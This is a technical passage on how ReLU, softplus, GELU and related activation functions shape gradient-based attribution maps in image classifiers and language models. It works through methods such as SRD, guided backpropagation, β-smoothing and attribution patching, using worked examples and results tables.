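Comparing values of c is the most informative, because only the treatment of suppressed effects changes. Raising c from 0 to ½, which recovers suppressed effects, reduced infidelity by 21% on the home loans, 11% on the hospital records and 8% on COMPAS, but by less than 5% on the other datasets. On FT-Transformers, the same change altered infidelity by less than 3% in either direction on every dataset.

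Counting suppressed effects in full can also make the scores worse. On the Titanic and forest data, c = 1 did worse than c = 0. One possible reason is that CAFE credits features for effects they didn't have. In the example above, x₁ gets a score of 1 at c = 1 for what it would have done without x₂, although removing x₁ leaves y at 0.

Attribution methods sometimes credit an input with an effect it could never have. Dejl and colleagues give the example of ReLU(−ReLU(1 − x)), which is 0 for every x. At x = 1, CAFE with c = 1 still gives x a score of 1 and the bias a score of −1, because it applies its rule to each unit separately.

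### Propagating from pre-activations

Han, Kim and Kwak (2024), in *Respect the Model*, argue for including inactive units on different grounds. They recorded which units in a classifier each image switched on and off, then ran the classifier on a blank image with that pattern frozen. VGG-16 still predicted the correct class for 57.5% of the original ImageNet photographs, compared with 69.8% when given the photographs. ResNet-152 did so for 61.2%, compared with 76.9%.

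When the pattern of active and inactive units is frozen, a ReLU network is a linear function of the input plus a constant, and a blank image leaves only the constant. This constant comes from the biases and is exactly the part of the output that gradient × input doesn't attribute to the input, so that part contains a lot of information about the image. But the experiment doesn't show how much credit an input deserves for switching a unit off, because the same pattern determines both which units are inactive and which are active.

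Their method, Sharing Ratio Decomposition (SRD), treats all the units at one image location as a single vector. The vector of pre-activations v is a sum of parts vᵢ, one from each location i in the layer below. Location i gets this share of the relevance:

μᵢ = (vᵢ · v) / (v · v)

The shares add up to 1. Because v contains the pre-activations, including the negative values that ReLU then sets to zero, a location can receive credit for lowering a unit's pre-activation.

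SRD can credit the wrong location. Suppose locations A and B contribute (2, 1) and (−1, −4) to a pair of units. The pre-activations are (1, −3), so the shares are −0.1 for A and 1.1 for B. After the ReLU, the units output (1, 0). If the rest of the network uses only the first unit, A raised the output and B lowered it, but B gets all the positive credit. This is because SRD credits B mainly for switching off the second unit, which the rest of the network doesn't use.

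Han and colleagues tested SRD on 752 ImageNet photographs with outlined objects. The table shows the results for full-resolution maps. "Pointing" is how often the highest-scoring pixel lay on the object or within a small margin of it. "Fidelity" is the correlation between the scores of 200 randomly chosen pixels and the drop in output when those pixels are removed. "Instability" is the largest change in the map under random noise, relative to the size of the noise, so lower is better.

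| Network | Method | Pointing | Fidelity | Instability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | Gradient | 0.793 | 0.093 | 0.181 |
| VGG-16 | Guided backpropagation | 0.892 | 0.022 | 0.100 |
| VGG-16 | SRD | 0.925 | 0.069 | 0.099 |
| ResNet-50 | Gradient | 0.654 | 0.063 | 0.172 |
| ResNet-50 | Guided backpropagation | 0.871 | 0.022 | 0.112 |
| ResNet-50 | SRD | 0.953 | 0.082 | 0.104 |

SRD located objects well, but its full-resolution maps had lower fidelity than the plain gradient on VGG-16. A coarser version, with 28 × 28 scores per image, had the highest fidelity of all methods tested (0.206 on VGG-16 and 0.142 on ResNet-50). A later section covers a test of SRD with other activation functions.

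These results don't isolate the effect of including inactive units, because SRD also uses vectors instead of single units and takes its starting relevance from a variant of Grad-CAM that subtracts the average over all classes. To separate these effects, Han and colleagues compared example maps by eye and found that maps computed from values after the activation function were too sparse.

### Deconvolution and guided backpropagation

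In the table above, guided backpropagation is nearly as stable as SRD. It owes its clean maps to a different change at the ReLU. Deconvolution, which Zeiler and Fergus introduced, and guided backpropagation, which Springenberg and colleagues developed from it, both apply a ReLU to the backward signal itself. If δ is the signal that arrives at a unit from above, the rules are:

| Method | Signal passes if | z = 2, δ = 3 | z = 2, δ = −3 | z = −1, δ = 3 | z = −1, δ = −3 |
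|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | z > 0 | 3 | −3 | 0 | 0 |
| Deconvolution | δ > 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Guided backpropagation | z > 0 and δ > 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The multiplier now depends on both z and the signal, so neither method fits the modified chain rule. Both methods can also hide evidence against a class, even when every unit is active. For example, when S = ReLU(x₁) − ReLU(x₂) is evaluated at (1, 1), the signal for x₂ is negative, so both methods block it. Yet setting x₂ to 0 would raise S by 1.

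*A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations* (Nie, Zhang and Patel, 2018) showed that guided backpropagation largely reconstructs the input image. The paper starts with a network that has one convolutional layer and random weights. A filter activates on an image patch if its weights point in roughly the same direction as the patch, so the average of the active filters resembles the patch.

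A small example shows what this does to the maps. Let the patch be (1, 0), and let the active filters be (1, 0), (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71). Suppose class A weights them −1, 1 and −1, and class B has the opposite weights:

| Method | Map for class A | Map for class B |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | (−1, 1.41) | (1, −1.41) |
| Guided backpropagation | (0.71, 0.71) | (1.71, −0.71) |

The gradient maps are exact opposites, as they should be for classes with opposite weights. The guided maps keep only the filters with positive weights, all of which point toward the patch. With enough random filters, their average approaches the patch for every class. The plain gradient is random noise in such a network because positive and negative weights cancel.

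Convolutional networks need relatively few filters for this effect because each filter covers only a small patch. In experiments with random weights, guided backpropagation produced a recognisable cat with 256 filters. Even 70,000 hidden units in a fully connected network gave a worse picture of a smaller image than 64 convolutional filters did. Deconvolution produced noise until Nie and colleagues added max-pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each neighbourhood. That value usually comes from an active unit, so deconvolution then behaves much like guided backpropagation.

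In a trained network, the filters respond to particular patterns such as edges, so the map loses smooth areas and much of the background and looks like a sharp drawing of the object. Nie and colleagues compared maps for two randomly chosen classes on each of 10,000 images. In VGG-16, the gradient maps differed much more between classes than the guided or deconvolution maps did. When the researchers imperceptibly altered a photograph of a panda so that VGG-16 classified it as a busby (a fur hat), the gradient map changed considerably, but the other two hardly changed.

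Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, found a similar weakness with a different cause in several other methods. One is a version of LRP that distributes relevance only among positive contributions:

rᵢ = Σⱼ rⱼ · max(0, wⱼᵢxᵢ) / Σₖ max(0, wⱼₖxₖ)

Each layer then multiplies the relevance by a matrix without negative entries. Sixt and colleagues proved that a long product of such matrices, under fairly mild conditions, sends every starting signal in the same direction. For example, suppose each layer has two units and passes 60% of a unit's relevance to one unit below and 40% to the other, in mirror image. Relevance that starts entirely in the first unit and relevance that starts entirely in the second end up as follows:

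| Layers crossed | Starting in the first unit | Starting in the second unit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| 1 | (0.6, 0.4) | (0.4, 0.6) |
| 2 | (0.52, 0.48) | (0.48, 0.52) |
| 5 | (0.5002, 0.4998) | (0.4998, 0.5002) |

After five layers, the map hardly depends on which unit the relevance came from. The later layers, which determine the predicted class, can therefore change little about the map except its overall scale.

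On 200 ImageNet images, these methods gave almost identical maps for the correct class and a random one. The ε-rule does not have this problem, because it equals gradient × input in ReLU networks. DeepLIFT also passed the tests. Its variant with separate positive and negative scores lets the two influence each other. When Sixt and colleagues removed this interaction, DeepLIFT failed as well.

The proof doesn't cover guided backpropagation, which still multiplies by negative weights. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (Zheng, Sang and Xu, 2025) offers a single explanation for both groups of methods. In their account, each rule removes terms that would make the backward signal less similar to the layer's activations. The signal therefore increasingly resembles the activations as it moves back toward the input, where it resembles the image.

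They also argue that later layers can affect the maps. Deleting most of the weights in the later layers of VGG-16 changed the maps much more than replacing the weights with random ones. However, this may not be a counterexample to the earlier proof, because the proof excludes some matrices that such deletions can produce.

Zheng and colleagues also explain that these maps can do well in deletion tests because high-scoring pixels feed many active units. Removing those pixels disrupts the prediction whichever class the map was meant to explain, so a good deletion score doesn't show that a map is specific to a class. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) still uses guided backpropagation as its example of a modified backward rule that fails sanity checks, such as the weight-randomisation tests in a later section.

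### Leaky ReLU, GELU and SiLU

Leaky ReLU has a slope of 0.01 for negative z, so a unit that would be dead with ReLU keeps learning at a hundredth of the usual rate and may recover. GELU and SiLU also have nonzero slopes for almost all negative z, but the slopes approach zero quickly as z becomes more negative. At z = −10, a SiLU unit outputs −0.0005 and a GELU unit outputs less than 10⁻²² in magnitude. Such a unit is dead for practical purposes, so the number of dead units depends on the threshold for calling a unit dead.

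None of these functions solves the suppression problem. The table repeats the example f(x₁ − x₂) at (1, 3), with the scores of x₁ and x₂ in that order and a zero baseline for Integrated Gradients:

| Function | Output | Gradient × input | Integrated Gradients | Occlusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, −1 |
| Leaky ReLU | −0.02 | 0.01, −0.03 | 0.01, −0.03 | 0.01, −1.02 |
| GELU | −0.046 | −0.085, 0.256 | 0.023, −0.068 | −0.041, −0.887 |
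| SiLU | −0.238 | −0.091, 0.272 | 0.119, −0.358 | −0.096, −0.969 |

With leaky ReLU, x₂ gets a nonzero score, but it is only about 3% of the effect of removing x₂. With SiLU, the Integrated Gradients score is a little over a third of the removal effect. Because GELU and SiLU both slope downward at z = −2, gradient × input gives x₂ a positive score for both, even though removing x₂ would raise the output.

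CAFE also works with these functions but can miss an input's effect where they dip below zero. Dejl and colleagues give the example of a GELU unit with inputs of −2 and −5. The unit's output is almost exactly 0, so CAFE gives both inputs a score of 0, even though the output would be −0.05 without the second input.

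## Kinks, noisy maps and unstable explanations

When a ReLU unit switches on or off, its slope jumps between 0 and 1, and the gradient of the whole network usually jumps too. The gradient stays the same as long as every unit keeps its state, so the input space splits into regions with one gradient each. A gradient computed in one region is exact there but may be badly wrong just across the border.

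The function S = x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂) outputs the larger of two features, and its ReLU switches between off and on at the border x₁ = x₂. The inputs (1.01, 1) and (1, 1.01) lie on opposite sides of this border. Both give an output of 1.01, but the gradient is (1, 0) at the first and (0, 1) at the second, so all the credit moves from x₁ to x₂. Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline has the same problem. The ReLU stays on along the straight line from zero to the first input and off along the line to the second, so the scores are (1.01, 0) and (0, 1.01).

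Softplus replaces the jump with a gradual transition:

| Activation function | Output at both inputs | Gradient at (1.01, 1) | Gradient at (1, 1.01) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 1.010 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Softplus, β = 100 | 1.013 | 0.731, 0.269 | 0.269, 0.731 |
| Softplus, β = 10 | 1.074 | 0.525, 0.475 | 0.475, 0.525 |
| Softplus, β = 1 | 1.698 | 0.502, 0.498 | 0.498, 0.502 |

A smaller β makes the gradient more stable, but it also moves the output away from that of the original function.

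### Shattered gradients

A deep network can have a great many borders, because the number of linear regions can grow exponentially with depth. In *The Shattered Gradients Problem* (2017), Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues studied how this affects the gradient in untrained networks with random weights. Their simplest network has one input, one output and 200 ReLUs in each hidden layer. They computed its gradient at 256 evenly spaced inputs between −2 and 2.

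With one hidden layer, the gradient behaved like a random walk, because each unit that switches on adds its own random weight to the total. Nearby inputs still had similar gradients. With 24 layers, the gradient looked like white noise, so its value at one input gave almost no information about its value at the next input.

The correlation between the gradients at two typical inputs is 1/2ᴸ, where L is the number of layers. The proof assumes that each input activates half of the units in every layer, and that a quarter of the units are active on both inputs. The gradient is a sum over active paths, and in a random network the weights of different paths are uncorrelated, so only paths active on both inputs make the gradients similar. Half of the units active on one input are also active on the other, so each layer halves the correlation.

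Skip connections slow this decay. Each layer then offers the signal two routes of equal strength. The skip route is open on every input and preserves the correlation fully, while the route through the ReLUs preserves half of it. On average, each layer preserves three quarters:

| Layers | Correlation without skip connections | Correlation with skip connections |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.001 | 0.056 |
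| 50 | 9 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 6 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 100 | 8 × 10⁻³¹ | 3 × 10⁻¹³ |

Real residual networks do much better than the right-hand column, because they also use batch normalisation, which rescales each unit's signal to a standard size. The signal on the skip route grows from layer to layer, so after rescaling, each new block adds a smaller share of the total. The correlation then falls only in proportion to 1/√L. For 100 layers, Balduzzi and colleagues predict a correlation of about 0.1, or 0.7 if the network also multiplies each block's output by 0.1. (They call this multiplier β, but it has nothing to do with the sharpness of softplus.)

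These results apply to untrained networks. Balduzzi and colleagues expect training to reduce shattering, but they leave open how training and shattering affect each other. The assumption about shared active units held on average in their networks with batch normalisation. Without batch normalisation, units responded more and more alike in deeper layers, so the formula probably exaggerates the decay in those networks.

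Shattering explains why saliency maps are unstable, but it takes a further argument to connect kinks with speckle. The theorem compares gradients at two different inputs, whereas speckle is a difference between neighbouring pixels in one map. A linear model has no kinks and the same gradient at every input, yet its map is still speckled if neighbouring pixels have very different weights. Shattering is nevertheless a common explanation for speckle. For example, *A Benchmark Study on the Reliability of Explainability Methods* (Kowsar, Rezaei and colleagues) cites it as a source of visual noise.

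### From kinks to grainy maps

Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025), in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, supply such an argument. They measure graininess by splitting a map into waves of different spatial frequencies, much as one can split a sound into tones. Fine speckle consists of high frequencies and broad patches consist of low ones. If S(ω) is the share of the map's power at frequency ω, the expected frequency is the average

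EF = ∫ ω S(ω) dω

They replace the pixel scores by their ranks first, so that the result doesn't depend on the overall size of the gradient.

Their main theorem concerns inputs such as photographs, in which neighbouring pixels usually have similar values, so values change gradually across the image. If the network's response to pixel values has a sharp bend, the gradient jumps where the values cross that bend, and the map shows a sharp difference between neighbouring pixels. More precisely, the theorem links the rate at which the map's power falls off at high frequencies to the corresponding rate for the network's response. They also show that averaging the activation function over Gaussian noise makes the power fall off faster. Softplus is close to such an average of ReLU.

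The proof replaces the network with a kernel model, which makes predictions by comparing an input with the training examples. Such a model describes extremely wide networks well under certain conditions, but not necessarily an ordinary image classifier. The proof also assumes only one training image and one image to explain. The part about smoothing uses β as a variance, although the paper defines it as an inverse variance. Correcting this makes the result match the direction seen in the experiments, where smaller β produces smoother maps.

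For the experiments, Mehrpanah and colleagues trained plain convolutional networks, without skip connections or batch normalisation, on Fashion MNIST, CIFAR-10 and two image sizes of Imagenette (a small subset of ImageNet). They repeated the training from ten random starting points for each. In all four settings, expected frequency rose with β on average, although individual networks varied. The table gives the results for Imagenette, multiplied by 10⁴:

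| Method | Expected frequency, ReLU | Gap, ReLU | Expected frequency, softplus (β = 0.9) | Gap, softplus (β = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.390 | 0 | 0.202 | 0 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.286 | 0.104 | 0.196 | 0.005 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.396 | 0.007 | 0.205 | 0.003 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.394 | 0.005 | 0.204 | 0.002 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.300 | 0.090 | 0.202 | 0.000 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.293 | 0.097 | 0.177 | 0.025 |

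Training with softplus instead of ReLU roughly halved the expected frequency of the plain gradient, to well below that of SmoothGrad on the ReLU network. Applying SmoothGrad to the softplus network therefore reduced the frequency only slightly further.

The "gap" columns refer to the explanation gap. SmoothGrad averages gradients over noisy inputs, and this average is the exact gradient of another function, the network's output averaged over the same noise. Mehrpanah and colleagues call such a function a surrogate and define the explanation gap as the squared difference between the gradients of the network and the surrogate, summed over the data. Most methods never construct their surrogate explicitly, so the table instead reports the absolute change in expected frequency relative to the plain gradient.

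This substitute is a weak measure of faithfulness. A large gap shows that a method has changed the texture of the gradient map, but the map can still be wrong when the gap is small. The measure ignores where things are in the map, which Mehrpanah and colleagues count as an advantage. Shifting a whole heatmap sideways, with pixels that leave one edge re-entering at the other, would give a gap of zero even though the map would then highlight the wrong pixels. Guided backpropagation also has a gap of zero on the softplus network, but this doesn't make it sensitive to the predicted class.

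### Where the result stops

Mehrpanah and colleagues stopped training once a network reached a fixed validation accuracy, which was only 60% on Imagenette. Because ReLU networks learn faster, this cap let them compare networks of similar accuracy. When they removed it and trained for about 200 epochs (passes through the data), networks with smaller β still had less grainy maps, but they were also less accurate, and the trend was less clear. The halving in the table therefore comes from networks that were not fully trained, and the reduction may differ in a finished classifier.

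Among other design choices, batch normalisation generally made maps much grainier. This fits Balduzzi and colleagues' finding that it makes most units switch on and off across the data instead of staying in one state. But skip connections, which reduce shattering, made maps slightly grainier, and depth, which increases shattering, had little effect. Mehrpanah and colleagues regard the conflict over skip connections as an open question. The two results may not conflict, because Mehrpanah and colleagues measured differences between pixels in trained networks, while Balduzzi and colleagues mostly measured differences between inputs in untrained ones.

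Mehrpanah and colleagues trained two vision transformers on Imagenette, one with ReLU and one with GELU, and the activation function made little difference. In theory, GELU should give smoother maps, but expected frequency was 0.248 with GELU and 0.239 with ReLU. Both values are far below the convolutional ReLU network's 0.390, so the architecture seems to matter more, though the networks also differed in other ways.

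SmoothGrad left the expected frequency of both transformers unchanged to three decimals, which suggests that its usefulness depends on the architecture too. Kowsar and colleagues compared eleven attribution methods on ImageNet and ten sets of medical images. SmoothGrad came first on eye images with the convolutional ResNet-50, but last overall with the transformer ViT-Base. They also found that stability and faithfulness have to be measured separately. For ViT-Base on ImageNet, Grad-CAM and a combination of Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad had the same average rank across six measures, but Grad-CAM's maps changed nearly three times as much under small perturbations.

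### How fast the gradient can turn

Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019) showed in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame* that two images that look alike and produce almost the same output can have completely different attribution maps. They attribute this to the shape of the surface formed by all inputs with the same output, since the gradient at each point is perpendicular to that surface. In a ReLU network, the surface consists of flat pieces that meet at sharp edges, where the gradient changes direction abruptly, while softplus rounds off these edges.

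For a softplus network, they proved a limit on how much the direction can change between two points p and q on the same surface:

‖n(p) − n(q)‖ ≤ |λ| · d(p, q) ≤ βC · d(p, q)

Here n is the gradient divided by its length, which leaves only its direction. d(p, q) is the length of the shortest path from p to q along the surface, λ is the surface's greatest curvature in the area, and C is a constant that depends on the weights. The theorem requires that the gradient doesn't shrink to zero nearby.

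In the example with two features, the surface is a curve. With ReLU, it is a right-angled corner, and the normalised gradient changes by 1.41 between (1.01, 1) and (1, 1.01). With softplus, C is 1/√2, or about 0.71. For β = 10, the bound on the change is therefore 7.1 times the distance, or 0.100, and the actual change is 0.0998.

The bound is much less informative for a deep network, because C can be very large and the route along a strongly curved surface can be much longer than the straight line between two images. The theorem shows that reducing β lowers the bound as long as the weights stay the same, but it doesn't guarantee that any particular network has stable maps. It also covers only the gradient, although Dombrowski and colleagues found that smoothing stabilised the other methods they tested.

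### Smoothing a trained network

The bound suggests a fix called β-smoothing, which computes the attribution map from a copy of the network that keeps the trained weights but replaces every ReLU with softplus. The original ReLU network still makes the predictions. Dombrowski and colleagues found that a β of about 1 worked well.

For a network with one layer, β-smoothing is the same as SmoothGrad with logistic noise, whose bell curve differs slightly from the normal one. Subtracting random noise ε from z makes the average slope of ReLU equal to the probability that ε is smaller than z. For logistic noise, this probability is σ(βz), which is exactly the slope of softplus. Normal noise with a standard deviation of about 1.7/β gives nearly the same result. If the unit has a weight vector w, the matching sharpness is β/‖w‖, because large weights amplify the noise.

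In deeper networks, SmoothGrad and β-smoothing differ. SmoothGrad adds noise to the input and averages the products of slopes along each path. β-smoothing in effect averages the slope at each unit separately and then multiplies the averages. DeepLIFT differs from Integrated Gradients in much the same way. Dombrowski and colleagues found the resulting SmoothGrad and β-smoothing maps visually similar. When they deleted pixels from the ImageNet validation images in order of their scores, accuracy fell faster with the β-smoothed ranking than with the plain gradient's, and about as fast as with SmoothGrad's. β-smoothing needs one forward and one backward pass, while SmoothGrad typically needs 10 to 50.

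However, β-smoothing also changes the forward pass, and the error from replacing ReLU can build up over the layers. *Efficient Training of Low-Curvature Neural Networks* (Srinivas et al., 2022) shows that applying softplus n times in a row, starting from zero, gives ln(n + 1)/β. With β = 1, ten applications give about 2.4, while ten ReLUs give 0. Real networks have weights between the layers, so the error may be larger or smaller. Anyone who uses β-smoothing should therefore check that the altered network still makes nearly the same predictions.

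Smoothing also helps measure interactions between features. In *Explaining Explanations*, Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee (2020) apply Integrated Gradients to its own scores to find how much feature j affects the score of feature i. Their method, Integrated Hessians, integrates the second derivative ∂²S/∂xᵢ∂xⱼ. In a ReLU network this derivative is zero inside every linear region, so the calculation finds no interactions, even though the features may interact strongly at the kinks. Janizek and colleagues solve this by replacing ReLU with softplus after training.

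For S = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) at (1, 1) with a zero baseline, Integrated Gradients gives each feature ½. If softplus with a very large β replaces ReLU, Integrated Hessians splits each ½ into about 0.33 for the feature alone and 0.17 for its interaction with the other, and the four parts add up to 1. A large β keeps the softplus network close to the original, but it squeezes the second derivative into a narrow spike that a numerical sum can easily miss. For a single layer, Janizek and colleagues prove that a number of summation steps proportional to β² is enough for a given accuracy.

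They justify the replacement by citing Dombrowski and colleagues for the claim that it barely changes a network's outputs or its attributions. This can be true only when β is fairly large, because β-smoothing uses small values of β in order to change the attributions.

### Training a smoother network

One can also train a network with softplus from the start instead of altering it after training. *Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* (Dombrowski, Anders and colleagues, 2020) begins with the Hessian, the matrix of all second derivatives of the output with respect to the inputs. The Hessian determines how fast the gradient changes along a path, so if the Hessian's norm never exceeds H, the gradient can change by at most H times the length of the path. Unlike the earlier bound, this one also applies when the output changes.

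For a fully connected network, H depends on the size of the weights and on the steepest first and second derivatives of the activation function. The second derivative of softplus is at most β/4. This suggests three ways to stabilise the gradient:

- using softplus with a small β,
- weight decay,
- adding the squared size of the Hessian to the training loss as a penalty.

Computing the full Hessian would take one backward pass per pixel, so the penalty uses an estimate of the Hessian's size based on its products with random vectors. The penalty has no effect in ReLU networks, whose second derivatives are zero except at the kinks. Weight decay still helps in ReLU networks, because smaller weights make the jumps in the gradient smaller.

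Reducing β without controlling the weights may not be enough, because softplus satisfies

(1/k) · softplus_β(kz) = softplus_kβ(z)

A network with β = 1 can therefore match one with β = 10 by making the weights into a unit ten times larger and the weights out of it ten times smaller. Dombrowski and colleagues found that the weights stayed about the same size for different values of β, so their networks did little of this rescaling.

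They trained convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 and added noise with a standard deviation of 2.5% of the input range to the test images. The table shows the average correlation between the maps before and after adding noise. The stabilised network combined weight decay, softplus with β = 10 and the Hessian penalty.

| Method | Ordinary ReLU network | Stabilised network |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.32 | 0.73 |
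| Gradient × input | 0.44 | 0.76 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.53 | 0.82 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.78 | 0.94 |
| LRP, positive contributions only | 0.91 | 0.98 |

All five methods became more stable, but the table doesn't show how much of the gain came from softplus. In a separate comparison with weight decay held constant, a smaller β made the gradient more stable. Accuracy was comparable to the ReLU network's when β was 5 or 10, and slightly lower when β was smaller. Very strong weight decay or a very strong Hessian penalty also reduced accuracy.

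Nie and colleagues and Sixt and colleagues found that the two most stable methods in the table produce nearly the same map whichever class is chosen. A map that mostly reflects the image changes little when the image changes little, so these methods' high correlations are no reason to prefer them.

Srinivas and colleagues deal with the problem of softplus at small β by subtracting its value at zero:

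s₀(z) = (1/β) ln((1 + e^(βz))/2)

This "centered softplus" outputs 0 at z = 0 for every β, as LRP requires. As β grows, it approaches ReLU, and as β shrinks to zero, it approaches the line z/2, whereas ordinary softplus grows without limit. In their low-curvature networks, each layer learns its own β, and training penalises large values. The networks also limit how much each layer's weights and batch normalisation can stretch a signal, so that they can't offset a small β by rescaling the weights.

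They measure curvature as the size of the Hessian divided by the size of the gradient, so multiplying a network's output by a constant doesn't change the curvature. A small perturbation of length r changes the gradient, as a fraction of its original size, by at most about r times the curvature. The table shows their results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100. The standard network uses softplus with β = 1,000, which is almost identical to ReLU but has a well-defined curvature.

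| Network | Average curvature | Accuracy | Training time per epoch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 271 | 77.4% | 100 s |
| Softplus with weight decay | 70 | 77.4% | 100 s |
| Low-curvature network | 70 | 77.3% | 160 s |
| Penalty on the gradient's size | 89 | 77.2% | 270 s |
| Low-curvature network with gradient penalty | 25 | 77.3% | 350 s |

A perturbation of length 0.001 can change the gradient by up to about 27% at a curvature of 271, and by up to about 7% at a curvature of 70. In tests with random noise, the low-curvature networks' gradients were up to ten times as stable as the standard network's.

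Ordinary softplus with weight decay reached the same curvature as the low-curvature network, with no loss of accuracy and no extra training time. That network's additional components helped only when combined with the gradient penalty. Srinivas and colleagues did not study self-attention, so these results are weak evidence about transformers.

Their results also suggest a second possible cause for the accuracy loss that Mehrpanah and colleagues observed and attributed to the network's reduced ability to learn fine detail. Mehrpanah and colleagues used ordinary softplus with β as low as 0.9 and no batch normalisation, so the growing offset at zero may also have made training harder. Training the same networks with centered softplus would help to separate the two explanations.

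### A surrogate or a different model

Mehrpanah and colleagues object to smoothing after training because the map then explains a surrogate that nobody has deployed. The surrogate may have unknown properties, and two networks that behave differently could have the same smoothed map. Training with smooth units avoids this because the plain gradient is already smooth and comes from the network that makes the predictions.

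The objection is correct for very small changes in the input, but a smoothed gradient can describe larger changes to the original network better than the exact gradient does. In the two-feature example at (1.01, 1), the ReLU output rises by 0.1 if x₁ rises by 0.1, but falls by only 0.01 if x₁ falls by 0.1. The exact gradient predicts a change of 0.1 in both directions, while the softplus gradient with β = 10 predicts about 0.05. The mean squared error over the two cases is 0.0041 for the exact gradient and 0.0020 for the smoothed one. If x₁ changes by only 0.005, the exact gradient's prediction is exact and the smoothed gradient's is off by nearly half.

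In *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019) found the same effect in trained networks. They measured infidelity, the mean squared error when the scores are used to predict how the original network's output changes under substantial perturbations. On handwritten digits, SmoothGrad reduced the gradient's infidelity from 4.12 to 1.84 and the largest change in the map under small perturbations from 0.86 to 0.23. For gradient × input on ImageNet, it roughly halved the largest change in the map, from 1.16 to 0.59, but infidelity barely changed, from 0.25 to 0.24. They also proved that smoothing reduces infidelity under certain conditions, mainly that the scores vary much more between neighbouring inputs than the network's responses do. This guarantee no longer holds with too much smoothing.

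Researchers who smooth after training can therefore claim that their map describes the existing network, provided they state the size of the changes it describes and test it on that network. β-smoothing has the further advantage that its surrogate is an actual network, so anyone can compare its predictions with the original's. But researchers who smooth can't claim that the speckle they removed was an error of the attribution method. If the network does respond to single pixels, the smoothed map hides a response that the exact gradient shows.

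Training with smooth activation functions can give a network an exact gradient that is also stable, sometimes without reducing accuracy. This may be a good option for a developer who can choose the activation function before training. But the resulting network may have learned to use different features from a ReLU network, so its clean maps can't explain a decision that an existing ReLU network has already made. The maps can also still be misleading when the network saturates, because an exact gradient measures only sensitivity.

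## Activation functions and attribution inside language models

Researchers who study language models often want to know which internal parts of a model produce an answer. They score single units, attention heads (the parallel parts of an attention layer), whole layers or learned features. Many of these scores come from gradients, so saturation and bends in the activation functions distort them too. Researchers can compare the scores with an exact result by changing an internal value and measuring the effect.

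### Activation patching and its estimate

Activation patching uses two prompts that differ in one detail, such as "The keys on the cabinet" and "The key on the cabinet". The researcher runs the model on both, then reruns the first prompt but overwrites one component's value with its value from the second. The component's effect is the resulting change in an output measure M, such as the logit of "are" minus the logit of "is". This resembles occlusion, except that the replacement value comes from a real prompt.

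Like occlusion, it needs a separate run for every component. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, count 2.7 billion units in the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla on a prompt of 1,024 tokens, since each unit counts once per token. Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, therefore proposed estimating all the effects from a single gradient. If a component has the value a on the first prompt and a′ on the second, the estimate is

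effect ≈ (a′ − a) · ∂M/∂a, evaluated at the first prompt

This takes two forward passes and one backward pass for all components together. Apart from the sign, it is gradient × input with the second prompt as the baseline.

Attribution patching treats the gradient as constant from a to a′. Suppose a model has a single unit, S = GELU(z), where z is −3 on the first prompt and 2 on the second. Swapping in the 2 raises the output from −0.004 to 1.954. But the slope at −3 is −0.012, so attribution patching predicts a change of 5 · (−0.012) = −0.06, which is far too small and has the wrong sign. For the reverse swap, from 2 to −3, the slope at 2 is 1.085, so the predicted change is −5.43, nearly three times the true change of −1.96. The estimate works well if the swap doesn't cross the bend in GELU near zero. From 2 to 3, the predicted change is 1.09 and the true change is 1.04.

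Scoring the unit's output instead of its pre-activation removes the error in this example, because S then changes one for one with the scored value. Kramár and colleagues score units after the activation function for this reason. In a deeper model, some error remains because the signal still passes through the later layers. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) compared estimated and exact effects for the connections between components and found a fairly weak relationship (R² = 0.27). The estimates were typically about twice the size of the exact effects.

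### Saturated attention and cancelling effects

Kramár and colleagues looked for components that matter but get a low score from attribution patching, and found two common causes.

One source of error in attribution patching is saturated attention. If only one word's key changes, its attention weight is a sigmoid of its match score. Suppose this score, measured relative to the other words, is 8 on the first prompt and −2 on the second. The weight falls from 0.9997 to 0.119, but the slope at 8 is only 0.0003, so attribution patching predicts a fall of 0.003. A repair is to recompute the softmax with the swapped query or key, which gives the exact change in the attention weights, and use the gradient only for the rest of the network. For all queries and keys together, this takes less computation than two extra forward passes.

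The other cause is cancellation between direct and indirect effects. Suppose a component raises the output by 10 directly but lowers it by 9 through a later layer, so its total effect is 1. If a bend in a later GELU makes the estimated indirect effect 10% too large, the estimated total is 10 − 9.9 = 0.1, a tenth of the true effect. Their remedy, GradDrop, repeats the backward pass once per layer, each time blocking the gradient through that layer, and averages the absolute values of the estimates. In the pass that blocks the layer carrying the indirect effect, the component's estimate is 10.

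AtP\* combines both repairs. Kramár and colleagues tested it on Pythia language models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. They counted the forward passes needed to find the components with the largest true effects, including the passes used to check each candidate by activation patching. Plain attribution patching beat the alternatives that patch many components at once, and AtP\* improved on it. For attention components, most of the improvement came from recomputing the softmax. GradDrop helped less when the researchers averaged effects over many prompts, because cancellation depends on the prompt, so they recommend plain attribution patching for units in that case. The tests measured how well each method ranks components, but not how accurately it estimates the size of their effects.

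### Averaging gradients along a path

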